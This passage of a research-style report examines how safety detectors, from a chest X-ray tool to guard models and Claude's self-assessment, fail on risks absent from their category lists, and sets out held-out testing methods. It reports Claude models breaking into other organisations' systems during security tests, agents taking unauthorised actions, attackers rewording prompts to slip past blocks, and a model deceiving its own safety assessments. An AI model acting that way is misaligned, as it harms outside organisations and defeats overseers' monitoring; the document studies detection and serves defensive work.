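Of the findings the software missed, 63 were not on its list. These included 13 cases of thickened bronchial walls, 11 of chronic lung abnormalities and six of bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. They make up about a quarter of the 239 findings in the radiologists' reports, far more than one would expect from a list covering 90% of diagnoses. Differences in vocabulary may account for a few. For example, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was not on the list, but emphysema, one form of it, was.

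The average sensitivity of 0.48 excludes all 63 findings that were not on ChestEye's list. It also excludes listed conditions that the software never reported, such as hilar prominence (an enlarged area where vessels and airways enter the lung), which the radiologists noted 12 times. Counting every finding equally, ChestEye found 54 of the 176 listed findings, or 31%. With the unlisted findings included, it found 23%.

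The two kinds of miss need different remedies. Miró Catalina and colleagues call for more training on real primary-care images, which could help the software find more of the enlarged aortas. That training would not help it detect thickened bronchial walls unless the developers also added that category.

Other studies have checked for findings the software wasn't trained to detect. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of emergency patients, included enlarged hearts and hiatal hernias, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The researchers argue that software would need to cover such findings to come close to a radiologist's role in a first assessment.

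A narrow product can still do its own task well. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three programs for detecting suspected lung cancer performed at least about as well as the human first readers and had higher detection rates. They also raised 0.065 to 0.147 false alarms per examination, compared with 0.002 for the human readers. These results cover only suspected lung cancer, so a hospital that replaced its first reader with such a program would still need someone to look for other abnormalities.

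### How readers treat an unflagged image

In most hospitals a doctor also reads the image and may catch a finding that the software misses. That depends on whether the doctor looks as carefully at images the software has not flagged. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tag may have made them read faster, but those examinations may also have been easier to read.

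The shorter reading times did not seem to lead to missed breast cancers, though the software was built to find breast cancer. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group.

When software misses a finding it was meant to detect, readers often miss it too. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers went along with the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed a finding. Their overall AUROC was still much higher with the AI (0.900) than without it (0.689).

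An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. They rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect could be quite different in size in ordinary use, because wrong advice was unusually common here and took the form of incorrect ratings rather than missing flags.

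Readers do not always trust software more than they trust people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

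These results all concern findings that the software was supposed to assess. A reader who knows which conditions are missing from its list might search for them more carefully, while one who takes "no abnormalities" literally might stop looking. The Catalan study cannot show which response is more common, because its radiologists reported the 63 unlisted conditions without seeing ChestEye's output.

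## Can a detector recognise a risk that nobody has named?

ChestEye could not report thickened bronchial walls because its makers had left them off the list. Developers have tried to make detectors less dependent on a complete list by replacing the missing training examples with one of four kinds of information: a rule written later, a general idea of harm learned from other harms, a record of normal cases, or the broad knowledge of a large language model.

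### Detectors that read a policy

Some guards judge a text by whatever policy the operator supplies with it. *RePolicy* (2026) puts DynaGuard and Granite Guardian in this class and describes Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as guards with predefined categories. The two classes overlap, since an operator can edit the categories listed in Llama Guard's instructions.

An operator can add a category to a policy-reading guard just by describing it in writing. The default policy of *SingGuard* (2026) covers more than 80 types of risk, and an operator can use all of it, cut it down, broaden individual rules or write new ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also accepts new categories in its instructions. It gives each category a probability, so an operator can set a different threshold for each.

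*GLiGuard* describes a much smaller model that reads the labels as part of its input. The input starts with the name of a task and a list of possible labels, each preceded by a marker, followed by the text to judge. The model processes all of this together, so its internal state at each marker reflects both the label's wording and the text. One small network then turns each of these states into a score. The makers trained the model on 14 harm categories. Because the same network scores every label, a user could add a fifteenth category and get a score for it, but nobody has shown that the score would indicate whether the text belongs in that category. The paper describes combining only the supported labels and leaves tests of other label sets to future work.

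Experiments at the gaming platform Roblox show how much such a guard can still depend on its training data. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard, a model designed to apply taxonomies it was not trained on. Roblox's policy has 25 categories, including some that general taxonomies lack, such as directing users off the platform and selling random items.

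The team trained a Llama model on 384,233 examples. Just over half came from three public datasets, each with its original taxonomy, so that the model would learn to follow whichever definitions came with the text. The other 173,831 were synthetic. A language model read a policy document and wrote prompts designed to get around the policy, three other models replied, and further models judged the replies.

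The table gives F1 in per cent on replies from a public dataset and on Roblox's own test.

| Model | Aegis 2.0 | Roblox test |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| Roblox Guard without synthetic data | 83.8 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o (general use) | 78.9 | 66.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 81.8 | 55.5 |
| WildGuard | 83.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.7 | 3.5 |

When trained without the synthetic data, the guard scored about two points lower on Aegis and 59 points lower on the Roblox test, although it received the taxonomy both times. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop. About 31% of the Roblox test is harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score 47%, more than twice the guard's score without synthetic data. Nandwana and colleagues write that the full model does well on this test without task-specific tuning, but its synthetic training data came from the kind of policy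 that the test covers. GPT-4o's score suggests that a strong general-purpose model can apply many unfamiliar rules that a guard trained on three public taxonomies cannot.

Even the 79.6% is weak evidence about the rarest rules, because eight of the test's 22 harm categories contain only 33 of its 892 harmful examples. The category for selling random items has two.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also takes a developer's policy as input. In tests that *ProGuard* reports, the 20-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 89.2% on prompts from public safety datasets and 73.3% on replies. DynaGuard-8B averaged 82.4% on the replies. These datasets mostly cover standard harms such as violence and hate, so the scores do not measure how well either guard would apply a newly written rule.

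Training on more varied policies may help. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained guards for AI agents on policies of one to 100 rules, including examples in which changing the policy changes the verdict. Its four-billion-parameter model was 89.3% accurate on the paper's own test but 71.8% on DynaBench, a separate test. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) measures more strictly whether a guard uses its policy. It pairs one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts and gives credit only if the guard gets both right. A guard that ignored the policy would give the same answer twice and score zero.

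Better training, including the Augmented Policy Training that Liu and colleagues tried, can make a guard follow its policy more closely, but it cannot add a rule that the policy's author never thought of. Before chatbots became known for reinforcing delusions, few operators would have thought to forbid a chatbot from agreeing that a user had made a mathematical breakthrough. Until someone wrote that rule, a policy-reading guard and a guard with fixed categories would probably both have let such conversations through. Once it was written, the policy-reading guard could have tried to apply it the same day, while the other would have needed new examples and more training.

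### Guards that can answer "none of these"

The Shanghai AI Laboratory released ProGuard in December 2025. The guard is meant to detect when a harm fits none of the categories in its instructions, and to propose a name for it. The name could help a reviewer decide what to look at and whether to add a new category.

The team started from a general-purpose model that reads text and images, and collected 87,024 examples. Language models sorted the harmful ones into 11 categories and 28 subcategories. Training then worked as follows:

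1. Put the taxonomy in the model's instructions, but shuffle the category codes at random. The model then cannot memorise that one code always means financial crime.
2. Delete some categories at random. If the right category is still on the list, the model has to give its code. If it is gone, the model has to answer that nothing on the list fits and make up a name for the risk.
3. Reward the model for correct answers. It earns a point for each correct verdict of safe or unsafe. On harmful examples it earns another half point for judging correctly whether the right category is on the list, and up to half a point more for the right code or a good name.

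To score a name, the team compared it with a list of synonyms for the deleted category, using a model that measures how close two phrases are in meaning. If m is the highest similarity to any synonym and a is the average similarity, then:

reward for the name = the largest of (m − 0.7)/0.6, (a − 0.6)/0.8 and 0

Suppose the model receives a scam request after the fraud category has been removed from its instructions, and it proposes the name "deceptive schemes". If m is 0.85 and a is 0.70, the two fractions are 0.25 and 0.125. The name adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75 on the category part. If the model files the scam under hate speech instead, it scores zero on this part.

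The team then tested models on the same task, with half the categories deleted from each of seven test sets. The table averages the published results over these sets. The naming score is the reward for the name, rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Model | F1 for noticing a missing category, lowest to highest | Average F1 | Average naming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard 7B | 56.9–67.9 | 62.3 | 21.4 |
| ProGuard 3B | 39.2–55.4 | 49.4 | 20.9 |
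| GPT-4o-mini | 31.7–57.1 | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0–43.2 | 26.4 | 13.0 |

The abstract of *ProGuard* reports a 52.6% improvement in detecting unseen risks but does not name the baseline. The figure is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points. Based on the averages in the table, the larger ProGuard model improves on GPT-4o-mini by 45% and on Gemini by 136%.

The scores are modest in absolute terms. If half the items in a test belong to deleted categories, a model that always answered "none of these" would have an F1 of 66.7%, which is higher than ProGuard's average. Such a model would be useless for sorting familiar harms, and the true share of deleted items varies with the random draw. The abstract's 64.8% gain in describing risks matches the average gain over Gemini in the table, but ProGuard still earns only about a fifth of the possible reward there. ProGuard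 was also trained to maximise this reward, while the other two models were not. When people compared pairs of proposed names, they agreed with the reward's ranking more than 80% of the time, so the reward roughly follows human judgement.

The test leaves out the first and most important step in detecting an unseen risk, which is picking it out of harmless traffic. Every item in the test was already labelled unsafe, so a model only had to classify the type of harm. ProGuard separates safe prompts from unsafe ones well, with an average F1 of 90.0% on public text datasets, but those datasets contain mostly familiar harms.

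The researchers also knew all the deleted categories already, which is how they could write the synonyms. Deleting "financial crime" from one set of instructions did not remove financial crime from the other training examples, and the base model's pretraining data probably covered it too. The model was trained to detect a gap in a list, using an idea of harm that it already had. This would help if a new risk resembled known ones but lacked a category. It would not help if the model didn't recognise the risk as harmful at all, because the model would not get as far as looking for a category.

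### Flagging whatever is unusual

An anomaly detector learns only from normal cases, so it can in principle react to a danger that nobody has imagined. This has worked where normal cases are similar, as with the real faces that μFlow learns from. Conversations with a chatbot vary far more, and most of the unusual ones are probably harmless.

The rarity of serious harm makes this worse. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful in some new way, and its anomaly detector has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These would be excellent figures for an unseen risk. The detector flags:

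- 0.78 × 100 = 78 harmful conversations
- 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999 harmless ones

A flagged conversation is 78 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, but harmful conversations are so rare that only one flag in 1,283 is right, a precision of 0.08%. At a minute per conversation, a reviewer would need more than 21 hours to find each harmful one and about 1,670 hours to read everything the detector flagged.

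The next table shows how far the false-positive rate would have to fall if recall stayed at 78%. This is an optimistic assumption, because a stricter threshold normally lowers recall too.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 44% |

A company can instead pass the flagged conversations to a slower, better detector. If that detector also had a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 61 harmful conversations and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged. A small team could read those in a few days. In practice, two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

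*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage search on a much larger scale, though for a risk that Anthropic had already identified. Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The first scan needed little computation because the staff knew what to look for. Even so, an earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

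Asking about one named harm can also keep the number of flags low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 check those chats for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one chat in 111,000. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to provoke the models. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The review does not establish how many harmful chats the model missed, and it could not have found fraud or delusions because the model was not asked to look for them.

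### Asking a general-purpose model an open question

A developer can also ask a capable language model whether anything about a conversation is unsafe. The model must then rely on what it learned about harm in general from pretraining and its own safety training. Of the four approaches, this one comes closest to looking for a risk without a description of it.

Anthropic has done this in its products since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The method adds little computation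 because the model has just processed the conversation and can reuse that work. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the extra computation at less than 2%.

The self-assessment question is open-ended, but Claude was trained to answer it. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote assessments for Claude to learn from. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for finding violations, choosing the right category and subcategory, and giving a priority close to the stronger model's. Self-assessment is therefore partly a taxonomy-based detector, though it is built on a far more capable model than most guard models.

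At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier treats as high priority. Detection seems to depend heavily on the model's capability. In a comparison of four model sizes at the same false-positive rate, 凤凰网 reports recall of about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest. This fits the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that spotting misuse is itself a capability and that more powerful models can catch the subtle cases.

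Anthropic also tested held-out categories by removing every example of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This is a stronger result than the Roblox guard achieved without its synthetic data, and it suggests that the model can assess fraud without being trained on assessments of fraud. But Claude's other training data surely included fraud and hacking, so the test does not show how the model would handle a harm that nobody had yet written about.

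The 78% is also measured against the stronger classifier's labels, so it is not recall in the usual sense. Suppose 200 conversations are really harmful, and the classifier flags 100 of them. Self-assessment flags 78 of those 100. The table shows two possibilities for the 100 that the classifier missed.

| Flagged by self-assessment among the 100 that the classifier missed | True recall | Reported recall |
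|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 78% |
| 40 | 59% | 78% |

In the first row, both models miss the same half of all the harm, and the reported figure does not reflect this. In the second row, self-assessment flags 40 of the harmful conversations that the classifier missed, but these count as false alarms. Comparing one model with another therefore cannot reveal a harm that both miss, and it penalises a detector for catching harm that its reference missed. Learning from a stronger model's assessments makes it more likely that both models will miss the same harms. As 凤凰网 points out, Claude will probably miss whatever its teacher cannot detect.

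Cases that people have followed up are better evidence, since they do not depend on agreement between models. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网, a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. 凤凰网 also reports that in September the method led to a group that was using Claude to automate investment scams on a large scale. These finds are important, but both harms appear in almost every taxonomy, so the other detectors had missed new instances of known harms. Self-assessment also detected AI agents taking actions their users had not authorised. This is further from what a content filter looks for, but developers of agent monitors already had a name for it.

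Open questions still produce many false alarms when harms are rare, since a 1% false alarm rate across 10 million conversations gives 100,000 of them. Anthropic reduces the review load by using the priority scores and grouping flags by customer every night, so that staff see the accounts with several serious flags in one day. If a customer has 20 harmless conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags that day is about 0.1%. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags at a recall of 78%. Grouping works less well when an account's false alarms share a cause, as a crime novelist's might, or when a harm is spread across many people who each have one conversation.

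The method is also weak at blocking attacks as they happen. In Anthropic's test, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it, because they learned from each block which wording to change. The company therefore runs it in the background, where users do not see the result. That does not help if the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also deceive them in its assessments.

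## Which tests reveal what a detector cannot see?

Anthropic removed every fraud example from the data that taught Claude to assess its own conversations, and the model still caught most fraud. Other developers can run this kind of test on their own detectors, but a careless version can make a detector look much better or worse than it is.

### The held-out category test

A full version of the test has six steps:

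1. Choose a category, such as fraud, and remove every example of it from the training data. This includes fraud examples filed under another category, such as illegal activity.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the test cases, whatever their labels. Developers often generate training texts in batches, so a reworded copy of a test case may remain under "deception" or even "safe". Software can list the training texts most similar to each test case, and a person can read the closest matches.
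3. Retrain the detector from the same base model with the same settings, preferably with several random seeds.
4. Set the threshold so that the retrained detector flags a fixed share, such as 5%, of a set of harmless texts. These texts should appear in neither the training data nor the test.
5. Measure recall on the removed category at that threshold.
6. Repeat this for every category. If the detector reads a policy, score it once with the removed category's name and definition in the policy and once without them.

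If the policy names the harm, the test measures whether the detector can apply a rule for which it has no training examples. Removing the name simulates a harm that nobody has listed. The shortened policy then needs a general clause, such as a ban on other serious harm, because otherwise the test would penalise the detector for following its instructions.

Removing a large category also shrinks the training set. To measure that effect separately, the developer can train a control detector after deleting the same number of examples at random from all categories.

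The harmless texts matter as much as the harmful ones. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only harmless examples used to train one version of a guard were safe requests that contain a harm-related word. This guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chatbot prompts a score near 1, which pushed the threshold up to 0.9995. Recall fell to 0.40, and to 0.18 on external data. An earlier run took its harmless training prompts from one collection and the prompts for setting the threshold from another. Every threshold rose above 0.99, and one retrained guard did worse than the original. A tester who looked only at recall might have blamed a lack of harmful examples.

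### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer leaves fraud out of the training data and tests three detectors on the same 100 fraud requests. The developer sets each detector's threshold separately so that it flags 5% of the same harmless texts.

| Detector | Recall on fraud |
|---|---|
| Trained on all categories | 0.90 |
| Trained without fraud | 0.55 |
| Base model, with no guard training | 0.75 |

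Removing the fraud examples lowers recall by 35 points. A comparable harm missing from the real training data might therefore go undetected almost half the time. The detector still does far better than chance, since flagging texts at random would catch only 5% of the fraud requests.

The base model catches 20 percentage points more fraud than the detector trained without fraud. Training on the other categories made the model worse at recognising fraud, much as ordinary fine-tuning on the Aegis data lowered recall on financial prompts. An operator who worries about unlisted harms might run the base model alongside the detector and accept the extra false alarms.

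The detector trained on all categories beats the base model by 15 points, which is how much guard training helps on a harm with plenty of examples. If a developer published only this comparison, guard training would seem to improve detection of every harm.

Suppose the recall of 0.55 was measured with fraud still named in the policy. If recall drops to 0.30 when the developer deletes that name, the detector was relying on the written definition, and operators can expect some benefit from writing a new rule as soon as a new harm appears. If recall stays at 0.55, the definition did not affect it.

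With 100 requests, a recall of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.65. The developer can compare two detectors more precisely by counting the requests on which they disagree. If the base model catches 25 requests that the retrained detector misses, and the retrained detector catches five that the base model misses, the 20-point gap in recall has an interval of roughly 10 to 30 points.

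### Fields, sources, dates and lengths

A detector can also fail on a familiar harm in an unfamiliar setting, so developers should hold out more than categories of harm from the training data. They can leave out all texts from one field, such as medicine, and test on medical fraud. They can train on data from before a certain date and test on later data, which will contain new products and new scams. They can also train on conversations of up to 10 turns and test on conversations of 50 turns.

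Holding out a source means leaving out every text from one dataset. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), a study of guard models that treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, compared different kinds of test set, including WildGuardTest and BeaverTails. WildGuardTest has the same taxonomy and labelling rules as the data the researchers used to adjust the guards. BeaverTails is a stricter test because it played no part in the adjustment and differs in both labelling rules and content, but a lower score on it could partly reflect disagreement about labels.

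It helps to vary one thing at a time and then combine the changes. These recall figures are also invented:

| | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar category | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Held-out category | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The new source alone lowers recall by 10 points and the missing category alone lowers it by 35, but together they lower it by 60. A developer who added the separate losses would expect a recall of 0.45 on a new harm from a new source, which is 15 points too high.

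### Detectors that cannot be retrained

A company that buys a detector usually cannot retrain it, but it can test the detector on harms that people first reported after the developer collected the training data. For the first Llama Guard, the test could include conversations that reinforce a user's delusions. It would also need harmless conversations that are just as long and warm in tone.

If the developer has not published a collection date, testers can use the release date instead, provided the model has not changed since. Hosted detectors often change, so testers should record the date of every run. OpenAI, for example, warns in the guide to its general moderation service that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

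Newly written prompts are useful too, because a detector's training data may include public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a test of ten guards on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and some from new sources. The researchers also had to check for guards that answered a prompt instead of classifying it. A script that only searched the output for the word "unsafe" could score such an answer incorrectly.

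Without retraining the detector, a tester cannot be sure that missing training examples caused a low score, because the new harm may be harder to recognise. If the guard's base model is public, the tester can subtract the base model's loss of recall from the guard's, as in the comparison of five guards on financial prompts.

### Comparisons that expose a hollow result

A detector may catch many cases of a held-out harm for reasons that would not help it catch the next one. In the worked example, the base model scored 0.75 on fraud and the detector scored 0.55, so guard training had made the detector worse at catching fraud. If the base model had also scored 0.55, guard training would have added nothing on fraud, and the detector's ability to catch it would have come from pretraining.

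A classifier that only counts words shows how many harmful requests can be detected from vocabulary alone. Such classifiers did nearly as well as probes on familiar harmful requests, so developers should also train one without the held-out category and test it on that category. If the word counter catches half of the fraud requests, fraud shares much of its vocabulary with the categories still in training. The detector's score of 0.55 would then be weak evidence that it has learned a general idea of harm.

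The test also needs harmless texts in the same format as the harmful ones. For "How do I make a fake invoice?", a good match is "How do I report a fake invoice?" A threshold that flags 5% of everyday chat might flag half of all questions about invoices. A recall of 0.55 on fraud would then mostly mean that the detector flags mentions of invoices.

### An audit with held-out lie types

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines what an outside auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more data or more computing power. For lie detection, one of the study's three tasks, the researchers trained probes on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

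Every lie in the training data came from an instruction to deceive the user about a simple fact, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Each model had 434 to 468 such factual statements, with 6 to 12 replies to each. The researchers put all replies about a statement in either the training data or the test data, so near-duplicates could not inflate the score.

The probes were trained at several levels of access. At the lowest level, a probe received only compressed word counts from the question and reply. The next level added a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and higher levels added the model's internal activations. The probes were then scored, without retraining, on three other types of lie from Liars' Bench. The table gives the average AUROC after training on 3,000 replies.

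| Held-out lie | Access | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | Text | 0.411 | 0.455 | 0.530 | – |
| | Text and word probabilities | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.762 | – |
| | Full | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | – |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | Text | 0.539 | 0.405 | 0.628 | – |
| | Full | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | – |
| The same, with only replies that deny knowledge | Full | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.624 | – |
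| False description of itself | Text | 0.725 | – | – | 0.654 |
| | Full | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |

With full access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. Llama's score fell least when the model described itself falsely. That test is also the most like the training data, because some of its lies follow an instruction to lie, as the training lies did.

The text-only probe is a word-count baseline. It averaged 0.86 on the familiar lies at its largest size and with the most data, so an auditor could detect many of them from wording alone. Goyal and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, which matched the best neural probes in almost every case.

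The Qwen probe's AUROC of 0.870 on denials of knowledge overstates how well the probe transfers. Of Qwen's 571 lies in this set, 540 deny knowing the answer, compared with 47 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that flagged every denial would have an AUROC of 0.96. On only the replies that deny knowledge, where lies and honest replies have the same format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.624. This figure is rough because only 47 of those replies are honest. Mistral's score barely changed in the same comparison, so its probe did not depend on the wording of the denial.

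An auditor who used only the familiar test would have kept collecting data, because scores on the familiar lies kept rising as the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 replies. Over the same range, the average score on held-out lies at full access fell from 0.695 to 0.668. It fell for seven of the 11 combinations of model and test set and rose for four. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets fitted the probe more closely to one type of lie. The extra replies also came increasingly from statements already in the training set, so the result does not show that more varied data would hurt.

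Deeper access also had mixed effects. The first layer of activations added 0.13 to the average AUROC on familiar lies. But on wrong answers to hazardous questions, Llama and Mistral probes did better with word probabilities than with full access. A regulator that used only the test on familiar lies to decide how much access auditors need might require access that does not help detect new types of lie.

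### The worst category and the average

The scores average 0.67 but range from 0.471 to 0.870. The Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing on wrong answers to hazardous questions, so an auditor who trusted the average would wrongly expect some ability to detect any new type of lie.

Overall accuracy or recall can hide complete failure on a small category. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a guard classified 3,900 harmful examples by category and got 76.7% right, slightly more than GPT-5.4. It correctly classified 259 of 293 examples of risky financial practices (88%) but only 60 of 114 examples of false beliefs (53%). If it had got every example of false beliefs wrong, its overall accuracy would have dropped by just 1.5 points.

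A detector's average score across held-out categories is a good forecast of its performance on an unseen risk only if the new harm resembles those categories in the same proportions, which nobody can check beforehand. Its score on the worst category gives some idea of how badly it can do. That score also matters for deliberate misuse, because people who probe a system will find out which requests get through.

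The severity of the missed content also matters, because a low score on suggestive content would be easier to tolerate than one on prohibited content. Kang and colleagues found that when attackers disguised harmful texts, WildGuard missed almost none from prohibited categories but noticeably more from suggestive ones.

The lowest score in a list is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80% in each of 15 categories, and a tester uses 30 cases per category. The lowest-scoring category will typically score about 67% by chance. Before drawing conclusions, the tester should measure recall in that category again on new cases.

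### How many cases are enough?

Catching every test case does not prove that a detector never misses. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
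|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The Roblox test has two examples in its category for selling random items. A guard that caught both could still miss more than three-quarters of such messages. Even a guard that caught thirty out of thirty could still miss nearly 10%, which is a lot for a serious harm.

If the detector misses one case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if it misses two, to about 6.3/n. The same rule applies to false alarms, so a detector that raises none in 300 harmless texts could still have a false-positive rate of 1%.

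Testing many categories requires more cases in each. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so with 14 categories the chance that at least one is too low can reach 51%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the tester can use 5.6/n as the bound for each category. A bound of 1% then requires about 560 cases without a miss in each category.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. A test set with ten rewordings of each of 30 requests has 300 texts, but it contains only as much information as 30 cases if the detector treats all ten rewordings alike. Repeated training runs may not be independent either. Goyal and colleagues trained 64 probes for each combination of access, data and probe size, but groups of eight shared the same data. Treating all 64 as independent would typically have made their confidence intervals less than half as wide.

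The bound covers only harms like those in the sample. Three hundred caught requests for fake invoices are no evidence about investment scams.

### Scope and limitations in a detector's documentation

Customers need to know what a detector covers before they can decide what to test. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). A model card describes a model's purpose, data and performance. This one has sections on definitions, duplicate removal, intended uses, performance by demographic group and known limitations. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) describes such openness as rare in this field.

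The classifier is meant to detect abuse images that nobody has catalogued, whereas hash matching compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known ones. Because the uncatalogued images are new examples of a known harm, a good score on them would show little about how well the classifier detects other harms.

Even within this one category, the card shows that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An overall recall figure would have hidden this gap. The cause could be too few training images of Black children, but the gap alone does not establish this, and Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

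According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse, which would spare reviewers much distressing work. But as with Claude's self-assessment, comparing two detectors does not show how many abusive images both miss.

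A detector's scope also includes its conditions of access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so people check the images it finds.

The guide to OpenAI's general moderation service shows why customers should read such documents closely. The service has 13 categories, but seven of them, including hate and harassment, work only on text. If a customer sends an image without text, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven, so a hateful cartoon would get the lowest possible score for hate without being checked for it. A field in the output lists which types of input each score applies to, but a customer who reads only the scores would miss it. The service also does not classify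 audio. When an AI agent uses tools, the service checks what the agent sends to and receives from a tool, but not the tool's description.

### Harms that nobody can hold out

An evaluator who holds out fraud from a detector's training data has to know what fraud is, collect examples and label them. Held-out tests therefore measure transfer to known harms, which may be easier to recognise than unimagined ones. A harm usually enters a taxonomy because people recognised it, often by its similarity to something they already considered harmful, so these tests omit future harms that resemble nothing in the taxonomy.

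Even if evaluators remove a harm from the detector's training data, the base model's pretraining data will usually have included it. A harm first reported after pretraining ended is a better test, but evaluators can use it only once someone has described it, and by then developers can write a rule for it.

Evaluators can make the test harder by removing related categories from the training data together. If only fraud is removed, the detector can still learn from examples of money laundering and impersonation. A developer could remove fraud first, then all financial crime, then every harm that involves deceit. If recall on fraud falls from 0.55 to 0.20 as more categories are removed (invented figures again), the detector was relying on examples of related harms, and it would probably do poorly on a new harm with no related examples in the training data.

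Tests cannot measure a detector's miss rate for a harm that nobody has imagined, because there are no test cases for it. The rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

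## How can unseen risks be found in use, and how many remain?

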